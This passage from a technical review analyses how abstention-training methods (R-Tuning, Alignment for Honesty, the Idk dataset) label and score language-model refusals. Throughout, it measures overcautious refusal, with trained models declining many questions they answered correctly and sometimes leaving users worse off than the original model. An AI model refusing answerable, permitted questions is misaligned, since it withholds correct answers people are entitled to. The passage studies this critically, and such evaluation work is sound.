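Here $p(a_j \mid q)$ is the share of the samples that gave answer $a_j$. The entropy is 0 for ten identical answers, 0.69 for an even split between two answers, and 2.30 for ten different answers. The method labels the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure" and the rest "sure". It doesn't use the reference answers for this sorting, but it still includes them in the padded training targets.

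Entropy measures how much the sampled answers agree, not whether they are correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the question gets a "sure" label. If the model answers a question correctly three times in ten, its sampled accuracy is 0.3, but the entropy is 0.61 if the other seven answers are all the same and 1.97 if they are all different.

The median cut labels half of the questions "unsure" however able the model is. Out of 1,000 questions, a model that answers 900 correctly will get at least 400 "unsure" labels on questions it got right, while a model that answers only 100 correctly will get at least 400 "sure" labels on questions it got wrong. If more than half of the questions have an entropy of 0, the cut falls among questions with identical scores, so the choice of which ones to label "unsure" is arbitrary.

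In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, a median cut on accuracy would fall among those the model gets right 60% of the time. That would suit a user for whom an error is 1.5 times as bad as a correct answer is good. If the model improved until its accuracy was 100% on more than half of the questions, the same cut would fall among questions it never gets wrong, and no finite penalty for errors would justify it. The model and question set therefore determine the threshold, regardless of the user's tolerance for errors.

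Where the cut fell had less effect in the experiments than expected. R-Tuning-U scored higher than R-Tuning in all six ParaRel comparisons, by up to 3.6 points, but in only two of six on MMLU. Average precision probably doesn't reflect the problem, since it depends on the order of the questions and not on where the labels divide them. The cut would matter much more to a user who relies on the words "I am sure".

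Zhang and colleagues were surprised that R-Tuning-U also beat a method that measures uncertainty directly at test time. That method samples ten answers to each test question from a model with ordinary fine-tuning, and uses the share that agree with the most common answer as its confidence. R-Tuning-U had a higher average precision in all 12 comparisons, but this baseline was weak. In 8 of the 12, the same ordinary fine-tuning scored higher when the ranking used the probability of a single answer, perhaps because counting ten samples leaves many questions tied.

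R-Tuning-U was also better calibrated than the sampling baseline. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.02 to 0.21, compared with 0.20 to 0.29 for the baseline. If confidence is well calibrated, a user can decide how bad an error is and directly set the threshold at the confidence where answering and abstaining are equally good.

### Lucky guesses

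On multiple-choice questions, R-Tuning takes the model's most probable option letter as its answer. When the model has no idea, that letter will still be right by luck on about a quarter of four-option questions, and all of these go into the certain set with a "sure" label.

The damage depends on how much the model knows. Suppose it knows a share $\kappa$ of the questions and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is then

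$$a = \kappa + \frac{1-\kappa}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \kappa = \frac{4a-1}{3}$$

Before training, LLaMA-13B answered 41.4% of the in-domain MMLU test questions correctly. The formula implies that it knew 22% of them and that lucky guesses made up 47% of its correct answers. For LLaMA-7B, which scored 26.8%, the formula implies that 91% of correct answers were lucky guesses. OpenLLaMA-3B scored 21.2%, which is below chance, so its labels on similar training questions probably carried very little information about what it knew. The calculation is crude because a real model can often rule out one or two options, but it fits the earlier table, where the two smaller models did little or no better on MMLU than declining at random.

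With padding, lucky guesses make the labels noisy but not wrong on average. If a model guesses on a group of questions and a quarter of them get the "sure" label, it should learn to be 25% sure, which is correct. But averaging out the noise takes many examples, and the MMLU training set had only about 2,400. With replacement, each lucky guess also leaves the training data with a confident answer to a question the model couldn't answer.

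More samples help rule out lucky guesses if the threshold is strict. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* puts the chance of guessing correctly ten times out of ten at about one in ten million with five options. With four options, it is about one in a million. If the threshold is loose, more samples make it easier to pass by luck. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of getting at least one of ten samples right, compared with 25% when it answers once.

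These calculations assume that the guesses vary. A model that always chooses B when it doesn't know will pass even a ten-of-ten test on questions where B is correct. Shuffling the options between samples would expose this pattern. *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling on multiple-choice questions and uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. If the model guesses evenly among four options, that probability is 0.25, and a threshold above 0.25 labels the question unknown.

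### Questions with no answer

Zhang and colleagues also tested R-Tuning on three sets of questions that nobody can answer. Some contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats, and others ask about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called the Leogoteo. Models trained with padding refused between 87% and 99% of these questions, and models trained with replacement refused even more, between 98% and nearly 100%. The original models refused between 2% and 28%, and models with ordinary fine-tuning between 1% and 35%, although the prompt allowed both to refuse.

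These test sets contain only questions the model should refuse, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. The figures therefore don't measure over-refusal. With replacement, OpenLLaMA-3B had some of the highest refusal rates, over 99% on two of the three sets, but it also answered only 6% of in-domain MMLU questions.

Nonsense questions may also be unusually easy to recognise. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations that draw on the model's real associations with a subject from those that don't. A LLaMA model trained to refuse 1,000 questions that produced the second kind refused 82% of new questions like them, but only 28% of questions where its associations produced the wrong answer. A model has few associations with a made-up subject like a Leogoteo, so its refusal to discuss one is weak evidence that it will decline to answer about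 a real person whose birthplace it has confused with another place.

### Later tests

Much of the later work that uses R-Tuning as a baseline tests replacement, the version from the appendix. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), for example, applies R-Tuning to models with retrieval. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes some of R-Tuning's over-refusal to similar questions with opposite labels.

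In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) also changed the labelling. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" only if every sample was wrong. They tested the models on four sets of factual questions without retrieval. For Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 11.3% of all questions on average, and correct answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. On net, that is nearly four fewer errors for each correct answer lost, where declining at random would avoid 2.7. For Llama 3.1 8B, errors fell from 53.1% to 33.5% and correct answers from 32.1% to 19.9%, a net ratio of 1.6, which is no better than random. Qwen answered only 21% of the questions after training, even though one correct sample in 256 was enough to keep an answer in the labels, so a low labelling threshold evidently doesn't guarantee high coverage.

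In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used R-Tuning's replacement method to prepare a 2-billion-parameter Granite model for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its responses. They compared this with placing refusals on a random 30% of the training questions. After reinforcement learning, the R-Tuning model answered 21% of mathematics problems correctly and 34% wrongly, while the random-refusal model answered 35% correctly and 26% wrongly. Jha and colleagues attribute the R-Tuning model's worse result to the number of refusals, since it was already declining about 60% of questions before reinforcement learning began. The result is weak evidence about the labels themselves, because the test had only about 100 questions and the models went through a second stage of training.

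*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* comes closest to replicating the original padding method. In it, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions and counted "unsure" as an abstention. Coverage ranged from 15% to 74%, and on average 29.0% of the remaining answers were wrong. For comparison, they took the models without this training, sampled ten extra answers to each test question, and kept the answers with the lowest entropy until coverage matched. Of those answers, 23.6% were wrong, and the error rate was lower than with the training in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

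This contradicts the 2023 finding that learning uncertainty works better than measuring it at test time. A better measure may partly explain the difference, since Zhang, Wang and colleagues grouped answers by meaning before calculating entropy. They also trained for four passes over the data instead of one, which gave the models more exposure to answers they hadn't known. They tested R-Tuning at only one coverage level per model and dataset, using the words "sure" and "unsure", whereas the 2023 experiments ranked answers by a numerical confidence. The 2026 result is strong evidence against relying on the model's stated certainty, but weaker evidence against using its probability of saying "sure" as a score.

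## Alignment for Honesty: one correct answer in ten is enough

R-Tuning had no real threshold to choose when it used one answer per question, and when it split questions at the median, the threshold depended on the question set. Yang and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in December 2023 and then at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, sampled ten answers to each question, so they had to choose a threshold, and they set it at 0.1. A question gets a refusal target only if all ten samples are wrong. This threshold would suit a user for whom an error is about a ninth as bad as a correct answer is good.

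"Alignment for Honesty" used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, released in 2023, and 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, chosen so that the model answered half of them correctly under greedy decoding. It turned the sampled accuracies into training targets in three ways, one binary and two graded. Because the model and the questions are the same each time, the comparison is direct evidence of what graded labels add.

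### Three scores for a change in behaviour

Yang and colleagues score the change from the original model to the trained one. Each question has an outcome before training and another after it, and each outcome is correct (C), wrong (W) or declined (D). Let $n_{CD}$ be the number of questions that the original model answered correctly and the trained model declines, and so on for the other pairs. Over-conservativeness, the over-refusal measure mentioned earlier, is

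$$S_{\text{over}} = \frac{n_{CD}}{n_{CC}+n_{CW}+n_{CD}}$$

Prudence looks at the questions that neither model answers correctly, and gives the share of them that the trained model declines:

$$S_{\text{prud}} = \frac{n_{WD}+n_{DD}}{n_{WW}+n_{WD}+n_{DW}+n_{DD}}$$

The honesty score is the average of prudence and the complement of over-conservativeness:

$$S_{\text{hon}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(S_{\text{prud}} + 1 - S_{\text{over}}\bigr)$$

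A model that never declines, always declines, or declines at random scores 50%. A model scores higher only if it declines a larger share of its errors than of its correct answers.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* gives an example with 100 questions, of which the original model answers 50 correctly and 50 wrongly. It describes several hypothetical trained models. The table shows two of them, here called A and B.

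| Before training | After training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 30 | 25 |
| Correct | Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Correct | Declined | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong | Declined | 40 | 40 |

Model A declines 10 of the 50 questions it used to get right, so its over-conservativeness is 20%. Its prudence is 40/50, or 80%, and its honesty score is 80%. Model B has an over-conservativeness of 30%, a prudence of 40/45, or 88.9%, and an honesty score of 79.4%.

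A's honesty score is slightly higher, but most users would prefer B, because both models answer 30 questions correctly and B gives only 15 wrong answers to A's 20. B's score drops 5 points for the five extra correct answers it lost and rises only about 4.4 for the five it gained, because those questions drop out of the prudence calculation. B would have scored slightly higher, at 80%, if it had declined those five questions instead of answering them correctly. Neither model loses points for the ten questions where a right answer turned into a wrong one. If a model learned to answer all 100 questions correctly, its prudence would be 0/0 and its honesty score undefined. The three scores work best when training changes only which questions a model declines. When training also changes the answers, a report should give ordinary accuracy as well.

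Their great advantage is that the "before" column always contains the same greedy answers from the original model, whatever threshold the researchers use to label the training data. Raising the threshold therefore can't turn a lost correct answer into a justified refusal, though it can under the ten-of-ten standard that Cheng and colleagues use.

The fixed standard also differs from the rule that produced the labels. Under the rule, the model should answer if one sample in ten is right, while the scores depend on whether a single greedy answer was right. The model was very unlikely to know the answers to about a quarter of the 8,000 training questions. If those are the questions with refusal targets, and the model got nearly all of them wrong under greedy decoding, then only about 2,000 of the 4,000 questions it got wrong had a refusal target. A model that reproduced the labels perfectly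 on similar questions would have a prudence of around 50%, and its remaining errors would be on questions that the threshold had labeled for answering.

### Three kinds of target for the same question

The Gimli question, with three correct samples out of ten, shows how the three versions differ.

| Version | Training targets for a question with three correct samples in ten |
|---|---|
| Absolute | One of the model's correct answers |
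| Confidence | One of the model's correct answers, after a phrase stating low confidence |
| Multisample | Three correct answers and seven refusals |

Absolute is the plain binary method from the first section.

Confidence uses the same refusal rule as Absolute, so the target is a plain refusal if none of the ten samples is correct. The methods differ only on the remaining questions, where Confidence states how confident the model is before giving the answer. Yang and colleagues made one variant that expresses confidence as a number (Confidence-Num) and one that uses words (Confidence-Verb), with six levels in the verbal scale.

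Multisample keeps all ten samples for a question as separate training examples instead of assigning one label to the whole question. It leaves the correct samples as they are and replaces each wrong one with "I don't know", so a question with nine correct samples contributes nine answers and one refusal. The training set grows tenfold, from 8,000 examples to 80,000.

### Results on TriviaQA

Yang and colleagues tested the three versions on other TriviaQA questions, with these results in per cent:

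| Version | Over-conservativeness | Prudence | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 9.94 | 47.70 | 71.30 | 68.88 |
| Confidence-Verb | 10.68 | 58.91 | 73.34 | 74.12 |
| Multisample | 15.89 | 67.72 | 68.88 | 75.91 |

Absolute's prudence is close to the 50% it would have if the model followed its labels exactly. The threshold is a less likely explanation for its over-conservativeness, because the model will rarely get all ten samples wrong on a question it answers correctly under greedy decoding. When the model refuses such a question, it has presumably in most cases mispredicted the label of a new question.

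Confidence-Verb declines many more of the questions that the original model got wrong and hardly any more of those it got right. Confidence-Num gives similar results, with a prudence of about 61% and an over-conservativeness of about 12%. Multisample has the highest honesty score but also declines the most questions that the original model got right.

Percentages of two groups of different sizes can hide what a user gains or loses. The original model answered about 74% of the test questions correctly, so one percentage point of over-conservativeness represents nearly three times as many questions as one point of prudence. Converted to counts per 100 test questions, and ignoring the few that a trained model newly gets right, the scores come to roughly this:

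| Version | Lost correct answers | Avoided errors | Avoided errors per lost answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 7.3 | 12.5 | 1.7 |
| Confidence-Verb | 7.9 | 15.5 | 2.0 |
| Multisample | 11.7 | 17.8 | 1.5 |

Declining at random would avoid only 0.36 errors for each correct answer lost, so all three methods choose much better than chance. But a threshold of 0.1 is meant for a user who considers an error one ninth as bad as a correct answer is good. For that user, a method has to avoid at least nine errors for each correct answer it loses. None of the three does, so the user would be better off with the original model. The threshold applies to the training labels, and a model that predicts those labels imperfectly avoids far fewer errors for each correct answer it loses.

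Confidence-Verb makes about three fewer errors per 100 questions than Absolute and gives about half a correct answer fewer, a trade nearly any user would accept. Multisample makes 2.3 fewer errors than Confidence-Verb but gives 3.8 fewer correct answers. That is worthwhile only if an error is at least 1.7 times as bad as a correct answer is good, which is doubtful for a trivia game.

Confidence-Verb's accuracy is almost the same as the original model's, although it declines nearly 11% of the questions that the original model got right. Either it now correctly answers some questions that the original model got wrong, or some of its responses decline but still contain the right answer and are counted as accurate. The number of lost correct answers is therefore a safer guide than the accuracy column to what a user would notice.

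Training worked better than prompting. When the researchers instead told the original model in the prompt that it could decline, prudence was about 34% and over-conservativeness about 12.5%. The prompted model avoided fewer errors than Absolute and lost more correct answers, about one for each error it avoided. One possible reason is that a prompt can make a model more willing to decline without making it better at picking the right questions to decline. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option made every tested model abstain much more often, and that the models answered most of those questions correctly once the option was removed. The paper therefore warns against reading every abstention as a sign of real uncertainty.

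### The threshold inside the honesty score

The honesty score has its own threshold, which is far from 0.1, so Multisample's first place in the honesty column doesn't show that it is the best method.

Let $A$ be the original model's accuracy on $N$ test questions. Losing one correct answer raises over-conservativeness by $1/(AN)$, and avoiding one error raises prudence by $1/((1-A)N)$, if the trained model has no new correct answers. The honesty score gives both the same weight, so an avoided error counts for

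$$c = \frac{1/((1-A)N)}{1/(AN)} = \frac{A}{1-A}$$

lost correct answers. By the break-even formula, the matching threshold is $c/(1+c)$, which is just $A$. A model with perfect knowledge of its own chances would therefore maximise its honesty score by answering only the questions on which it was more likely to be right than it was on average.

On TriviaQA, that puts the score's threshold at about 0.74 and its penalty for an error at about 2.8 correct answers. The labels use a penalty of only a ninth of a correct answer, so a method can raise its honesty score considerably by declining more often, even if it is no better at choosing which questions to decline.

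Changing only the threshold changes the honesty score, even when the model's knowledge stays the same. On the invented set of 1,000 questions, a model that followed the labels exactly would score 71% at a threshold of 0.1, 85% at 0.5, 78% at 0.9 and 69% at 1.0.

This also makes honesty scores awkward to compare across models. A model improved to 95% accuracy would have an implied error penalty of 19, so the score would favour declining questions the model gets right nine times in ten.

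### Did grading help, or did the models just decline more?

Yang and colleagues also trained the Absolute version with higher thresholds. Prudence and over-conservativeness both rose, as expected when more questions count as unknown. The researchers present raising the threshold as a simple way to get a safer model if users care most about trustworthy answers. These higher-threshold versions are a harder baseline for the graded methods than Absolute at 0.1. If the graded methods only make the model decline more often, a developer could get the same result by raising the threshold in the binary method.

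The falling returns described earlier give a rough upper bound for the binary method, since each additional lost answer should avoid fewer errors than the last. Absolute gained 47.70 points of prudence with 9.94 points of over-conservativeness, or 4.8 per point, so each further point of over-conservativeness should add at most 4.8 points of prudence. At Confidence-Verb's over-conservativeness of 10.68%, the binary method should therefore have a prudence of at most about 51%. Confidence-Verb has 58.91%, so by this estimate it lies above the binary method's curve.

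The same limit for Multisample is 76%, and its actual prudence is 67.72%. The limit is loose this far from Absolute's own position, so we can't tell from these figures whether Multisample is on the curve.

A model of refusal published later gives a more precise estimate for both. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), each question has two hidden scores with a joint normal distribution, one for how inclined the model is to refuse and one for how likely it is to be wrong. The model refuses when the first score is above a cut-off $\tau_r$ and is wrong when the second is above a cut-off $\tau_w$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores, the share of questions that the model both answers and gets right is

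$$a = \Phi_2(\tau_r, \tau_w; \rho)$$

where $\Phi_2$ is the cumulative distribution of two correlated normal variables. Raising or lowering $\tau_r$ changes how often the model refuses while $\rho$ stays the same. A higher $\rho$ means that refusals fall on errors more often, which leaves more correct answers at any given rate of refusal. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* uses this to see whether a model that refuses more under one prompt than another has merely moved along a curve of constant skill.

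Fitting the formula to the TriviaQA scores gives a correlation of about 0.42 for prompting, 0.65 for Absolute, 0.74 for Confidence-Verb and 0.73 for Multisample. The two graded methods, Confidence-Verb and Multisample, are about equally good at choosing which questions to decline, and both are better than the binary method, Absolute. Multisample has a higher honesty score because it declines more questions, about 30% of the total, compared with 23% for Confidence-Verb and 20% for Absolute.

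The fit can also be used to estimate how much of each gain comes from declining more questions and how much from choosing better which ones to decline. If Absolute declined as many questions as Multisample and kept its correlation of 0.65, its honesty score would be about 72.4%. Half of Multisample's seven-point lead over Absolute would then be due to declining more, and half to choosing better. Declining more would account for about 1.6 points of Confidence-Verb's 5.2-point lead. These estimates, calculated from the published scores, assume a normal distribution and assume that retraining Absolute at a higher threshold would leave its correlation unchanged. Either assumption may be wrong.

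The second assumption may not hold. At a threshold of 0.1, lucky guesses put many questions in the known set that the model rarely answers correctly. A threshold of 0.3 would move most of them to the unknown set, and the cleaner labels might teach the model to better distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. Some of the apparent benefit of grading could then come from avoiding a particularly noisy threshold. A fair test would train the binary method at several thresholds and compare each version with a graded version that declines equally often.

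Zhang and colleagues do something similar in their 2026 comparison of abstention training with untrained confidence scores. They count each trained model's correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on a common set of questions, then use the confidence scores to select as many questions to answer as the trained model answered. They include only questions on which every method gave a valid response, so that formatting failures aren't mistaken for good or bad abstention.

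### Why a stated confidence might improve refusals

The comparison between Absolute and Confidence is the cleaner of the two because both use the 0.1 threshold and train on the same number of examples, with refusals on the same questions. It seems odd that changing the wording of the answers would change which questions the trained model refuses. Two explanations seem possible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

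Learning to grade its confidence may help the model decide when to refuse. To predict whether a known question carries a phrase of high or low confidence, the model has to estimate how often it gets such questions right, and it needs the same kind of estimate to decide whether to refuse. Absolute doesn't train the model to distinguish a question it gets right one time in ten from one it always gets right. Confidence-Verb's six verbal levels also put the known questions with the lowest accuracy next to the refusals on a single scale, so a model that is unsure about one of these questions may refuse it. That would explain how Confidence-Verb reached a prudence above the 50% that its labels imply.

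The other explanation is an artifact of greedy decoding, which makes the model refuse when the opening of the refusal is more probable than any other opening. If a model gives a 60% chance to answering and a 40% chance to refusing, it will normally answer. But if the 60% is split evenly among three different statements of confidence, each has only 20%, and the model refuses. How often this happens depends on where the phrases begin to differ, because phrases that share their first words don't split the probability until later. This effect would mainly make the model decline more often, so it can't easily account for the better choice of which questions to decline, though it may account for some of the rest.

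None of the four scores uses the stated confidence. A response that names Gimli counts as an answer whether its confidence is low or complete. The difference could matter a good deal to readers, because it lets them discard the doubtful answers themselves. The scores therefore measure how grading confidence affects refusals, but not this benefit to readers, which is the most obvious reason for wanting it.

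Some later methods report confidence separately from the response. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cites Yang and colleagues' work as evidence that retraining all of a model's weights for honesty can harm its answers. Its method uses one greedy answer and 20 sampled answers per question, twice as many samples as in the 2023 experiments. It trains only a small set of added weights and an output for a numerical confidence score, with squared error as the penalty. This penalty is smallest when the score equals the average of its targets, so the score can keep the differences between 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 that a binary label loses. A developer can also set or change the refusal threshold after training.

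### The implicit threshold in mixed targets

Multisample has no stated threshold, but it behaves as if it had one. Suppose that the model's true accuracy on a question is $p$. On average, a share $p$ of the question's training targets are correct answers and a share $1-p$ are refusals. If $r$ is the trained model's probability of refusing, the part of the training penalty that depends on $r$ is

$$-(1-p)\ln r - p\ln(1-r)$$

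which is smallest at $r = 1-p$. A model that fits the data perfectly will therefore refuse the Gimli question with a probability of 70%. With random sampling it would still answer three times in ten. With greedy decoding it declines every time, because refusal is the most probable response.

More generally, a greedy model declines when $1-p > p$, which means its accuracy is below 0.5. The implicit threshold may be higher, because correct answers can begin in different ways, which splits their probability, while refusals use a fixed text.

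The binary method has a similar effect. Absolute gives a question a refusal target only if all ten sampled answers are wrong, so in a group of questions that the model can't tell apart and answers with accuracy $p$, the share with refusal targets is $(1-p)^{10}$.

| True accuracy | Refusal targets under Absolute | Refusal targets under Multisample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 90% |
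| 0.3 | 3% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.7 | under 0.01% | 30% |
| 0.9 | under 0.01% | 10% |

Most targets are refusals when $p$ is below about 0.07 under Absolute and below 0.5 under Multisample. If a model fits these targets, greedy decoding turns both Absolute's binary label and Multisample's graded label into thresholds for refusing. Multisample's threshold is closer to the one inside the honesty score. Yang and colleagues did not test this argument, but it agrees with the higher refusal rate they measured for Multisample.

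A model that fit the training targets perfectly would also stop giving the wrong answers. On the Gimli question, the targets include Gimli and refusals but never Thorin Oakenshield, so the model can learn not to give that answer. A new question has no targets to show which candidate answers to discard, so the model can only rely on something more general it has learned, such as refusing when no candidate stands out.

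Multisample's training set is also ten times as large, so the model sees more refusals and several wordings of each correct answer. Either could help even without any grading. A better control would also train Absolute on ten examples per question and set its threshold at 0.5. If Multisample still did better, the mixture of targets would explain the advantage.

### Questions from other sources

Yang and colleagues also tested the trained models on three question sets from outside TriviaQA. The first consists of ordinary factual questions with unambiguous answers. The second has 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could hardly have known about. The third has 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered correctly.

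On the ordinary questions, Absolute declined about 31% of the original errors and roughly a tenth of the correct answers. Confidence-Verb declined about 51% of the errors and 14% of the correct answers, and Multisample about 65% and 24%. The falling-returns limit again puts Confidence-Verb above Absolute, which should reach no more than about 43% of the errors if it declined 14% of the correct answers. Multisample again lost many more correct answers than the other two methods.

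The other two sets show the clearest advantage for stated confidence. On questions about new papers, which the model couldn't know the answers to, Absolute declined only about a third, while Confidence-Verb declined about 80% and Multisample about 86%. On the easy questions, where every refusal is a mistake, Absolute declined about 8%, Confidence-Verb less than 4% and Multisample over 9%. A higher threshold can't produce both of Confidence-Verb's improvements over Absolute, because it would increase refusals on both sets.

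Questions about papers published after a model's training may have features that make them easy to spot, as the nonsense questions in the R-Tuning tests did, so a refusal rate of 80% probably overstates how well the model detects gaps in ordinary knowledge. The same caution applies to Absolute, though, which was trained on the same refusals and still answered most of these questions.

### What 284 multiple-choice questions did

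Transfer was much worse on MMLU, the four-option exam. After training on TriviaQA alone, Multisample declined only about 10% of the questions the original model had got wrong, and Confidence-Verb about 3%. Adding 284 MMLU questions to the training data raised Multisample's prudence to 78.95%, but it also raised its over-conservativeness to 44.61% and lowered its accuracy from about 50% to 33.73%. The same addition raised Confidence-Verb's prudence only to about 15% and its over-conservativeness to about 5%, and left its accuracy almost unchanged.

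Fewer than 300 extra questions in a set of more than 8,000 seem too few to do this. Lucky guesses are a likely explanation. A model that guesses among four options will nearly always get at least one of ten samples right, so a threshold of 0.1 labels the question known. Multisample turns each wrong guess, about three-quarters of the total, into a refusal. If the model were guessing on 200 of the 284 questions, Confidence would add about 11 refusals to the training data and Multisample about 1,500. The same samples would then teach the model mostly to answer multiple-choice questions under Confidence and mostly to refuse them under Multisample.

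Multisample's honesty score on MMLU after the addition works out at 67.17%, about 14 points higher than before, but its accuracy fell sharply. The original model answered a little under half of the questions correctly. Per 100 questions, the retrained model gave about 21 fewer correct answers and made about 42 fewer errors. That trade-off is worthwhile for a user who considers an error at least half as bad as a correct answer is good, but not for a student who wants the best possible mark on an exam that doesn't penalise guessing.

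## The Idk dataset: ten correct answers out of ten

Yang and colleagues count a question as known if the model gets at least one of ten samples right. Cheng and colleagues require all ten to be right, so the model learns to decline many questions it usually gets right. They published their method in January 2024 and presented it that July at ICML, a machine learning conference.

The labelled questions form the Idk dataset, short for "I don't know". It was built from TriviaQA for Llama 2 7B chat and has 78,899 questions for training, 8,763 for validation and 11,313 for testing. The model's answers were sampled at temperature 1 from only the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. A threshold of 1.0 would be even stricter without this limit, because including unlikely tokens would make ten correct answers out of ten harder to achieve. The refusal target is always the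 same sentence.

The ten-of-ten rule labels 45.05% of the test questions known and 54.95% unknown. The untrained model answered 60.35% of all the test questions correctly under greedy decoding, so at least 15.3% of the test questions are labeled unknown even though the model answered them correctly. A model that learned the rule perfectly would decline to answer these questions.

### Four quadrants and a truthful rate

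Cheng and colleagues sort the trained model's responses into four "knowledge quadrants".

| Quadrant | Response | Label of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Ik-Ik ("I know I know") | Correct answer | Either |
| Ik-Idk ("I know I don't know") | Declines | Unknown |
| Idk-Ik ("I don't know I know") | Declines | Known |
| Idk-Idk ("I don't know I don't know") | Wrong answer | Either |

Their main measure is the truthful rate, the share of all $N$ test questions in the first two quadrants:

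$$T = \frac{n_{\text{Ik-Ik}} + n_{\text{Ik-Idk}}}{N}$$

They consider it the most important one because it gives the probability that a user receives a truthful response.

The label affects the score only when the model declines to answer. Declining a question labelled unknown earns a full point, so answering it can never lead to a higher truthful rate, however likely the model is to be right. A wrong answer and a refusal to answer a question labelled known lower the rate equally.

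### What fine-tuning did

Of the test questions, the model after supervised fine-tuning answered 28.57% correctly and 6.00% wrongly, and declined 46.19% that were labelled unknown and 19.24% that were labelled known. Its truthful rate was 74.75%, compared with 66.93% for the original model prompted to say "I don't know" when it didn't know. The fine-tuned model answered only about a third of the questions, but about 83% of those answers were correct.

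The trained model gave 31.8 fewer correct answers and 33.7 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the untrained model. It avoided about 1.06 errors for each correct answer lost, compared with 0.66 if it had declined questions at random.

The 19.24% in the "wrongly declined" quadrant understates how many correct answers were lost, because the "rightly declined" quadrant also contains some. Based on the published counts, the untrained model had correctly answered at least 739 of the questions where refusal was scored as right. The number is probably nearer 1,400, an eighth of the test set, unless training turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

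About half of the lost correct answers are due to the threshold, and half to the model's failure to reproduce the labels. A model that followed the labels exactly would lose about 15 correct answers per 100 questions and avoid nearly all of the 40 errors. The trained model lost about 16 more by declining to answer known questions, and still made six errors.

The trained model gave about 4.8 correct answers for each wrong one, so it is worse than a model that never answers for any user who considers an error more than about 4.8 times as bad as a correct answer is good. The view behind a threshold of 1.0 is that no number of correct answers makes up for an error, and anyone who holds it should prefer the model that never answers.

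### Preference training on the same labels

Cheng and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of the preference training described in the first section. They first fine-tuned the model on half of the Idk dataset, then sampled its responses to the other half to build the pairs. For a question $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the training penalty is

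$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, and $\beta$ controls how strongly. The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning penalty on the preferred response, with a small weight $\alpha$.

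They added the second term because the model sometimes failed to reproduce the refusal sentence exactly. A program detects refusals by searching for that sentence, so it misses a reworded one. The truthful rate was 66.14% without the second term and 77.89% with it at $\alpha = 0.01$.

Another method, best-of-ten, trains a second model on such pairs to score responses. The fine-tuned model then writes ten responses to each test question, and the highest-scoring one becomes its answer. The project's code page, OpenMOSS's *Say I Dont Know*, gives a breakdown that matches the paper's best-of-ten result. The table compares the methods, with results as percentages of all test questions.

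| Model | Correct | Declined, labelled unknown | Declined, labelled known | Wrong | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.35 | 0 | 0 | 39.65 | 60.35 |
| Fine-tuned | 28.57 | 46.19 | 19.24 | 6.00 | 74.75 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 10.01 | 12.10 | 77.89 |
| Best-of-ten | 38.37 | 40.59 | 11.53 | 9.51 | 78.96 |
| Always declines | 0 | 54.95 | 45.05 | 0 | 54.95 |

The threshold alone doesn't determine how often a model answers. The labelling rule is the same for all three trained models, but the fine-tuned model answers 35% of the questions and the DPO model 51%. Plain fine-tuning gives 10.7 fewer correct answers and 6.1 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than DPO, so it is better only if a wrong answer is at least 1.8 times as bad as a correct answer is good. Best-of-ten is better than DPO for anyone who would give up one correct answer to avoid 2.8 wrong answers, but it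 needs ten responses to every question.

DPO doesn't seem to have made the model better at choosing which questions to decline. The last section compared Yang and colleagues' methods using the model of refusal from *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*. Applied here, it gives a correlation between refusals and errors of about 0.54 for plain fine-tuning, 0.51 for DPO and 0.58 for best-of-ten. By this estimate, DPO's higher truthful rate comes from declining less often. The estimate assumes that training changed which questions the model answered but not its answers.

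Later work suggests that the effect of preference training depends on the model. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested models that read images and text. Supervised fine-tuning and a related method raised refusal rates to between 84% and 95% in one test condition. DPO, a form of preference training, produced refusal rates of 40% and 31% in two InternVL3 models but 89% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Some responses combined a refusal with an answer, so a high refusal rate didn't guarantee that the model had abstained.

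### Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 1.0

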